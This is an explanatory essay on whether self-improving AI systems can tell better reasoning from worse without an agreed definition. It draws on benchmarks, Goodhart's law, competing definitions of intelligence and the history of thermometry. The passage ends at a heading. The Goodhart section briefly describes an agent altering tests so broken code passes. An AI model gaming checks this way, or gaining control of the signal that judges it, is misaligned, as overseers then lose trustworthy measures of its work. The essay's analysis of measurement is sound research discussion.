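# Whether a system can recognise general reasoning ability without an agreed definition or a clean measure of it

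## The argument and the terms it uses

General reasoning ability is the capacity to draw sound inferences and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about exactly what the phrase covers. They cannot observe the ability directly, so they infer it from how a person or a machine does on tests. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) want their products to reason better, and some now use AI systems to help improve them. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which is then better at designing the next. Each round needs some way to tell which of two machines is better.

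### The improvement loop

In the everyday version, someone changes a model, runs it on a test, keeps the change if the score rises and discards it if not, then starts again.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid describes a small working example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" project. An agent (a language model that can act on a computer) edits the code that trains nanochat, a small language model. The agent then trains the model for a few minutes and checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the loss has dropped, the agent keeps the edit. It ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that also worked beyond the trial runs. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

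Nobody had to tell the agent what a good language model is, because the validation loss settled that. Suppose one of the discarded edits had left the loss where it was but made the model quicker to notice a contradiction. The agent would have thrown it out with the rest. It would also have kept an edit that lowered the loss and made the model a little worse at noticing contradictions. (Both edits are invented, to show what the rule would do with them.)

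Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built a self-improving system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, write that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". Their standard example is an agent that rewrites its own code, counts how many programming tests the new version passes, and keeps whichever version passes more. Such an agent can get only as good as the test can measure. When they ran a long search with a fixed test, the search stalled because all the strong candidates scored about the same, which left no basis for choosing between them.

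The choice of test also matters well before that ceiling. According to Iacob and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Anthropic's Claude score nearly the same on the standard coding tests, but two harder tests rank them in opposite orders. GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which uses rewritten tasks so that models can't rely on memory, while Claude does better on FrontierCode, which tests whether the code is fit to merge into a real project. A loop that selected on DeepSWE would presumably produce a different system from one that selected on FrontierCode, even though each would show progress on its own test.

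Making the test harder as the agent improves would raise the ceiling, but a rising score means little if the standard behind it has drifted. The Red Queen system prevents this drift by replacing an evaluator only when the new one does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, which the designers hold out of the search. Iacob and colleagues concede that this also ties the standard to what those examples can already measure.

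Schmid would not call most of this recursive. An agent that edits code, reruns the test and begins its next task unchanged is only iterating. If it saves a new tool or skill, so that a changed system handles later tasks, it has improved itself. Schmid reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that also raises the standard it has to meet, without gaining control of the signal used to judge it. He finds no public system that does so yet.

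### Training and testing a language model

A language model, such as Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training. One method is to train the model to imitate worked examples, such as questions about contracts with answers that lawyers wrote. Another is reinforcement learning with automatic checking, where the model gets no answer to copy. It makes many attempts at, say, an algebra problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In the simplest set-up, the checking program ignores everything before the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number by a bad argument earns the same reward as a sound one.

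A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Terminal Bench, for instance, consists of jobs that a system has to carry out by typing commands into a computer. Models saturate a benchmark when they score so near the top that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, models now take only months to saturate tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

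The score measures the model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Schmid reports that an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on the harness around a model named Kimi K3. The agent improved how the harness retried failed steps, detected loops and handled running processes. Without being retrained, Kimi K3 went from solving 69 of 89 tasks to 79, a gain of about 11 percentage points.

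A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the one that matters. Lines of code are a familiar proxy for a programmer's output. Anthropic has said that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes that figure as self-reported and unaudited. A company wants useful software, but the line count also rises when a program uses three hundred lines to do what thirty could.

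Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target. For example, while nobody rewards an agent for passing the programming tests, a pass is decent evidence that the code works. Once someone rewards passes, the agent can also earn them by altering the test so that broken code passes, which Schmid mentions among the known failures. Theorists have built formal models of when the law applies and how strong its effect is.

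Psychologists use the word "construct" for something that people can only infer from behaviour on tests, such as general reasoning. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct it is said to measure.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the worry fits into a few lines.

1. To improve a system's general reasoning, someone or something must be able to tell better reasoning from worse.
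2. General reasoning has no agreed definition and no clean measure.
3. Benchmark scores therefore stand in for it.
4. Selecting systems for their benchmark scores can lower abilities that the benchmarks omit.
5. A loss in an ability that nobody tests goes unseen.

The conclusion is that a system could get worse at what matters while every reading improves.

To see how the premises combine, suppose a laboratory selects versions of a model by their scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Every benchmark question has an answer, so the highest-scoring versions are those that always keep going until they reach one. Over many rounds of selection, the model gets worse at noticing when a question rests on a false assumption. The benchmarks contain no such questions, so this decline doesn't lower the scores. They rise each month, and the laboratory concludes that the model's reasoning has improved.

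Premise 4 is about what can happen, so the conclusion is too. Nothing in the list specifies how often selection does this kind of damage or how large the damage is. The argument also doesn't depend on any ability being impossible to measure. An unmeasured ability here is one that no test in use is sensitive to, whether or not somebody could build such a test. The laboratory in the example could easily write a test for false assumptions, but it hasn't.

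People who reject the argument dispute different parts of it. Someone who thinks that reasoning abilities mostly rise together will reject premise 4, since improving the tested abilities should then improve the untested ones too. Someone else may accept that the untested abilities suffer but deny that the damage stays hidden, because staff and customers use these models all day and would complain. A third person may object much earlier, saying that nobody needs a definition to tell good reasoning from bad. Related arguments reach different conclusions. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) holds that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, which is a claim about gains that fail to spread and does not require any ability to decline.

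### What "the system" and "know" can mean

Whether the system could know that its reasoning had got worse depends on what the system is. It might be a single language model that answers a question several times, grades its own answers and trains on those it graded highest. It might be an automated research loop like Karpathy's, which runs an agent, some training code and a test together without a person looking at each result. Or it might be a whole laboratory, with researchers, many benchmarks and customers, that can stop to build a new test.

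A lone model, a research loop and a laboratory differ in what they can check a result against. The model can use only the judgement that produced its answers. A research loop has an external score, and Schmid observes that current systems work best when the agent has no control over whatever does the scoring. A laboratory also has staff who can reject a score they don't believe. The argument might therefore hold for a lone model but not for a laboratory, or it might apply to a laboratory only when its staff are too rushed to question the score.

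"Knowing" what general reasoning is can mean being able to define it, measure it or recognise it. Defining it means stating what counts as general reasoning and what does not. Measuring it means assigning numbers that go up when there is more of it. Recognising it means picking out the better of two pieces of reasoning when they are shown side by side.

People often recognise what they cannot define. No script can tell whether prose is well written, as Iacob and colleagues point out, but editors choose between drafts every day. On the Arena Leaderboard, people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, without anyone having to define a good answer. Stanford HAI gives the top ratings in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,495 for xAI. It is less clear what the voters were recognising, since a person may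 prefer an answer for its tone or layout as easily as for its reasoning.

The distinction exposes a gap between premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 requires only that someone can tell better from worse, and recognition might be enough for that. Premise 2 rules out a definition and a clean measure, but not recognition. Premise 3 therefore needs a further assumption, that recognition is too slow, too expensive or too unreliable to guide decisions. This is plausible for an automated loop, because an agent that runs 700 experiments won't stop after each one for an expert's opinion. It is less plausible for a laboratory choosing between two finished models, which could consult an expert.

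### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

This question is practical as well as philosophical because people no longer do all the proposing and testing. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a job from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic compiled the 26% figure itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that no standard method exists for such a count and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

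METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has provided a partial outside check. It spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's best guess is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

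Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one of the main pieces of evidence, a plot of test scores for every model Anthropic had built. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the assessment's finding that scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also allowed for error in the other direction, since automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

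Two weeks later, another group at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly judges the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the course of automated AI research, and notes that almost all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

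## Competing definitions of general reasoning

Premise 2 is that general reasoning has no agreed definition. Exact definitions exist, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Most of these definitions are of intelligence or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range of mental abilities that a person has. Reasoning is one part of that range, and it isn't clear exactly what counts as reasoning.

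### Reasoning, knowledge, skill, problem solving and intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and it classes knowledge under memory. Suppose a student writes out Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every step follows from the last, but if she learnt the proof by heart, she has shown knowledge and no reasoning. An examiner could check by asking her why Euclid multiplies the primes together and adds one. That usually works with students, but it works less well with a language model, because the explanation may have been in its training text too.

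Skill is good performance at one kind of task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by working through the consequences of millions of alternatives, which resembles deduction. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. One could say that Deep Blue reasoned, but only about chess, or that it had a skill and did not reason. Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. On that view, Deep Blue's search might count as reasoning while Kasparov's quick recognition of a familiar position might not.

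They also say that their framework covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. It therefore leaves open whether an answer came from matching or from inference. An examiner who sees only the answers can tell the two apart only by setting problems so unfamiliar that matching would fail.

Burnell and colleagues treat problem solving as a composite ability that draws on reasoning, planning and remembered facts. People can solve a problem while reasoning badly. For example, crossing out both 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid because it also turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. Legg and Hutter give an example of good reasoning that leads to a bad outcome. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says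 yes, but on that round, unknown to the player, the man shoots anyone who does, so only someone unable to spot the pattern is likely to survive.

Intelligence is an even broader concept. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple agent that keeps a table of its past observations, actions and rewards. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. They rate it as more intelligent than Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. It generalises from past cases, which is induction of a sort, but a rat that has learned to press a lever does the same, so it's doubtful whether the agent reasons.

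### Reward across every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts on it.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It fixes how likely each observation and reward is after each action, so it includes the goal.
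- E is the set of all environments that have computable rules and a limited total reward.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by how simple it is to describe. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same share. Legg and Hutter chose theirs to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ +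 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Deep Blue scores very low on this formula because chess is a single complex environment and the machine does badly in the rest. The sensible player of the banknote game scores well because noticing a pattern helps in most simple environments.

Nobody can compute K, though. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

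K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine lengthens the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for a translator between the two. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the score. Suppose agent P earns a reward of 1 in environment X and nothing in environment Y, while agent Q does the opposite. If X takes 10 bits to describe and Y takes 15, P scores 32 times as high as Q. On a machine that swaps these lengths, each description changes by only 5 bits, but Q now scores 32 times as high as P.

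*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. A few lines of code can describe a coin-flipping game but not a court case or a hospital ward, so most of the weight goes to environments that few people care about.

The formula is also an odd definition of reasoning because it does not mention reasoning. Legg and Hutter deliberately place no limits on an agent's inner workings, so an agent that used invalid steps would get the same score as one that reasoned validly, provided both earned the same rewards.

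### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to treating skill as intelligence. With enough data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some terms, his measure for one task is:

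generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice material. Priors are the knowledge the system had before starting the task, and experience is the information it received while learning the task. Chollet averages the result over a chosen set of tasks, weighting each by how much success at it matters.

Suppose two players know the same amount about board games and reach the same standard at a new one, but one needs 50 games and the other 50,000. They would be rated equally in a tournament, but on Chollet's definition the player who needed 50 is far more intelligent. Similarly, if a laboratory trains a new version of a model on a hundred times as many algebra problems and its algebra score rises slightly, the new version has more skill but may be no better at learning, or may be worse. Someone who selects models on the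 score alone won't find out whether their ability to learn has changed.

Chollet's definition is hard to apply because its denominator includes a system's priors. A language model's priors include whatever it absorbed from an enormous body of text, and nobody knows how much of that is relevant to a given puzzle. A person's priors include the results of evolution, which are no easier to count. Chollet's full version also can't be computed exactly, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. His practical substitute was ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few examples and need little background beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting.

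### People as the yardstick

For over a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in a hierarchy, with a single general factor at the top, several broad abilities such as processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Almost all major individually administered intelligence tests now draw on the theory.

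*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
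| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues give reasoning 10 of the 100 points in their total. Induction gets 4, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) get 2 each, and planning and adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone) get 1 each. GPT-5 lost the point for adaptation and 2 of the 4 for induction. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task, with examples, and leave the grading to whoever applies the list, so two careful graders could reach different totals. They see the open list of tasks as a strength because a developer can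 more easily train a model on a fixed set of questions.

Burnell and colleagues also name ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine these. They propose to test a system in three stages:

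1. Give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers keep them away from training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

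Both frameworks have ten headings, but they disagree about what counts as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) include planning and theory of mind, while Burnell and colleagues (2026) put planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics its own domain, while Burnell and colleagues split it between reasoning and problem solving. Burnell and colleagues also class fluid reasoning, the ability to find a pattern and apply it to a new problem, as problem solving. If a model improved only at planning, its reasoning score would rise under the 2025 definition but not under the 2026 one.

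The human baseline differs as well. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a degree. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with the range of performance among the adults in their sample. A system could therefore outperform half the sample on every faculty and still score well below 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

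Human abilities are an attractive yardstick because people are the only accepted example of general intelligence. But test designers chose tasks that separate one person from another, and those tasks may be poor tests of machines. Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that mental arithmetic and memory for digits, once hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities won't matter for AI systems, and that the systems will have other abilities that the researchers' list omits.

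### Paid work

The economic approach judges a system by the paid work it can do rather than by its mental abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The corresponding measure would be the share of all paid work that a system can do, with each task weighted by what people earn for it.

This is probably the right quantity for forecasting employment, but it fits reasoning badly. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly understood AGI to be an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has made billions without being generally intelligent.

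Wages also change for reasons unrelated to the system. In an economy where translators earn 40 in total and plumbers earn 60, a system that can only translate does 40% of the paid work. If cheap machine translation then pushes the translators' earnings down to 10, the system's share falls to 10 out of 70, or 14%, even though it has lost no ability.

### Weights and rules for combining

Each of these definitions needs a list of tasks, a weight for each task and a rule for combining the results. Legg and Hutter add up scores across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Chollet lets the evaluator choose the tasks and weights, then averages the results. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten domains equally but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. The economic definition takes its weights from the labour market.

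Burnell and colleagues come closest to avoiding the problem, because they publish a separate score for each faculty and no total. They still need to combine results from several tasks into each score. They also suggest asking whether a system beats the median person on all ten faculties, a criterion it would fail by falling short on any one of them.

The weights and the combining rule can each change a result completely. Suppose system A scores 60 in each of ten domains, while system B scores 75 in eight domains and 0 in the other two. Both have an ordinary average of 60. A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p makes low scores reduce the result more, so A scores higher than B when p is below 1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean is used instead,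 which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 60 | 48 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 0 |

Averaging the square roots of B's scores gives 0.8 × √75, and squaring that gives 0.64 × 75 = 48. B's geometric mean is 0 because its scores include a zero, which makes their product zero.

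In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applies this method to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. The ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another, and he thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in all of them. He calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 drops from 58 to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7. The 58 is his figure for GPT-5's ordinary average, one point above the published total. By the same calculation, system A would keep its 60 and system B would get about 21.

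The calculation handles zeros poorly. GPT-5 scores 0 for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which stops a single zero from making the whole mean 0. If he had used 1 point out of 100 instead, the published scores would give a geometric mean of about 39. Nobody can measure the difference between a score of one in a million and one in a hundred on a memory test, but it changes the result by more than 20 points.

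The reasoning score is just as sensitive to how its parts are combined. GPT-5 gets 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, or 70%. When Fourati combines the five parts by a geometric mean, the score falls to 19% with the original weights and 5.5% with equal ones, almost entirely because GPT-5 misses the point for adaptation. He offers two outside checks. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than its score of 58 to its results on the second version of Chollet's puzzles, and GPT-4's score of 7 nearly matches its result of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These checks are weak support because percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance.

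The right rule depends on what the system is used for. If every job draws on all ten abilities, system B fails at every job, and the geometric mean describes it well. If most jobs draw on only one or two, B is better than A at most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues seem torn, since they use the ordinary average but warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

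The choice of combining rule matters when a loop selects systems by a total score. Suppose a search starts from system A and produces a version that scores 76 in eight domains and 0 in two. Its average is 60.8, so a loop that selects on the average keeps it and loses two abilities. The tests covered those abilities, but the average hid the loss. Leaving an ability out of the tests has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

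People who weight abilities differently can sometimes still agree on how two systems compare. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, and higher in seven. It therefore ranks level with or above GPT-4 under any positive weights and any scoring rule that never penalises a better score. The exception is Chollet's definition, which could rank GPT-5 lower if it needed disproportionately more training to reach its scores. The other definitions can disagree about the ranking only when one ability rises and another falls, which is the case premise 4 describes.

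### The dispute in *Nature*

In an article published in *Nature* in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within each). They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, since nobody requires these of a person.

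Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the real humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors conclude that the leading models pass the Turing-test and expert tiers. They respond to the complaint that models make things up by pointing out that people have false memories too.

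Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later published a short reply in *Nature*, which they expanded into a longer essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The essay makes two main charges. The first is that Chen and his co-authors have changed the meaning of AGI, which used to require flexible competence in new situations and now seems to require only high scores. The second is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people and succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but few would credit them with flexible reasoning.

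In one comparison, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often matched. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway, even when the material included warnings of uncertainty.

The charge about meaning is weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take the original sense from Legg and Hutter, who scored agents purely by the rewards they earn. That is a definition by behaviour, a kind that Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject a few paragraphs later. Early definitions of the term can also support either side. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book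 whose definition includes some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems.

The economic evidence is weak for different reasons. Some of it dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. It also includes an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a separate letter to *Nature*, argues that because people built language models and know they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, the models' behaviour can be explained without any appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It's hard to see how any machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism produces everything it does. People would fail too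 if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim in *Nature* back to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it's made of. If so, some of the critics are rejecting functionalism, and no test result could change their view.

If everyone involved had a complete record of how today's models behave on every task anyone could set, Chen and his co-authors would still disagree with Vannacci, so their dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues might concede some points. They claim that models do well under test conditions and deteriorate in real settings that differ only modestly, and the record would show whether that's true and how often. They would still have their objection about process. Most of the disagreement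 therefore looks verbal, but part of it is a factual question about how well models perform outside tests.

For a laboratory, that factual question is the useful one. Two versions of a model can both pass the expert tier and still differ in how often they detect that the evidence is insufficient for an answer. That difference can help the laboratory choose which version to keep, and whether either counts as AGI is irrelevant to the choice.

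## Whether something can be measured before it is defined

Premise 2 combines two claims, that general reasoning has no agreed definition and that it has no clean measure. People can measure something before they can define it, so the lack of a definition does not by itself explain the lack of a measure. Instrument makers were selling thermometers in the early 1700s, but physicists had no satisfactory definition of temperature until the 1850s.

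### The circle

Someone checking a thermometer has to compare its reading with the true temperature of something, but to learn that temperature she needs a thermometer she has already checked.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature* ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, breaks the problem into four steps:

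1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so she infers it from something observable, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), that connects the two.
4. To find f by experiment she would have to know the values of both X and Y, but X is what she is trying to measure.

This caused practical trouble because thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. Suppose a maker marks each one 0 at the liquid's level in melting ice and 100 at its level in boiling water, then divides the space between into equal degrees. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100, but not in between.

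| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If mercury expands evenly with temperature, then alcohol and water don't, and thermometer readings alone can't show which liquid does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly, and that people had to choose one as the standard.

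A laboratory checking a reasoning benchmark faces the same problem. It would have to compare the scores with how well the models really reason, but its evidence about that comes from other benchmarks and people's opinions. Psychologists face this problem when they study people, and Kellen, in *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, partly blames their slow theoretical progress on a failure to acknowledge it.

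### How thermometry got out

People first judged temperature by touch. They could tell ice from boiling water this way without any theory, but touch is sometimes wrong. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. In the 1600s, investigators built thermoscopes, which were tubes with no numbered scale in which air or liquid expanded and shrank. They trusted thermoscopes because the readings agreed with touch in the clear cases. They could then use one to show that the lukewarm water was equally warm for both hands.

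Putting numbers on the tube required fixed points, which are states that always have the same temperature. Boiling water was one candidate, but its temperature varied with the air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water, which was steadier. Investigators could check steadiness without a scale by seeing whether the liquid returned to the same mark.

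In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers at the temperatures in between by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale water boils at 80, so equal amounts at 0 and 80 should make a mixture at 40, and an accurate thermometer should read 40 in it. In a mixture that should have been at 40, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. He concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

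Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, and avoided theories of heat as far as he could. If two thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, whatever temperature is. This reasoning assumes only that a real quantity has a single value in a given situation.

Mercury thermometers disagreed with each other at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 250 degrees, mercury thermometers made from four kinds of glass read between 250.05 and 253. At 350, two of them were 6.5 degrees apart. Regnault then filled two air thermometers with air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340, so he chose air.

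Regnault's test could rule out a bad thermometer but could not prove that any thermometer was correct. Broken thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would pass because they agree with each other. Regnault never showed that air expands evenly with temperature, as NYU's notes on a later chapter point out, and a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer at about 320 degrees. He also relied on a mercury thermometer, a kind he had rejected, to correct for a little air in the air thermometer's thin tubes. The correction was small, and mercury thermometers agreed well enough at the low temperatures involved.

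A theoretical definition followed within a decade. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based it on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body, turns some of it into work and releases the rest, Q₂, to a cold body. He defined the ratio of the two temperatures by

T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the hot body's temperature is four thirds of the cold body's, counting from absolute zero. The definition doesn't depend on any particular liquid or gas, so physicists could use it to work out how far off a real gas thermometer was. The corrections for air were small. The modern definition of the kelvin instead fixes the value of a constant of nature.

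Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. On this account, they work out what temperature is while working out how to measure it. This circularity is harmless because the measurements could have failed to agree. Regnault's air thermometers might have disagreed as badly as the mercury ones did, so their agreement was evidence.

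Logicians began with arguments that nearly everyone could see were good or bad, and worked out rules from them. They now use those rules to correct people's judgement in harder cases. For example, many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. It is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. The rules cover only deduction, which is one part of reasoning, so a doctor can't use them alone to decide which of two unlikely diagnoses to investigate first.

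### Three views of what a mental test measures

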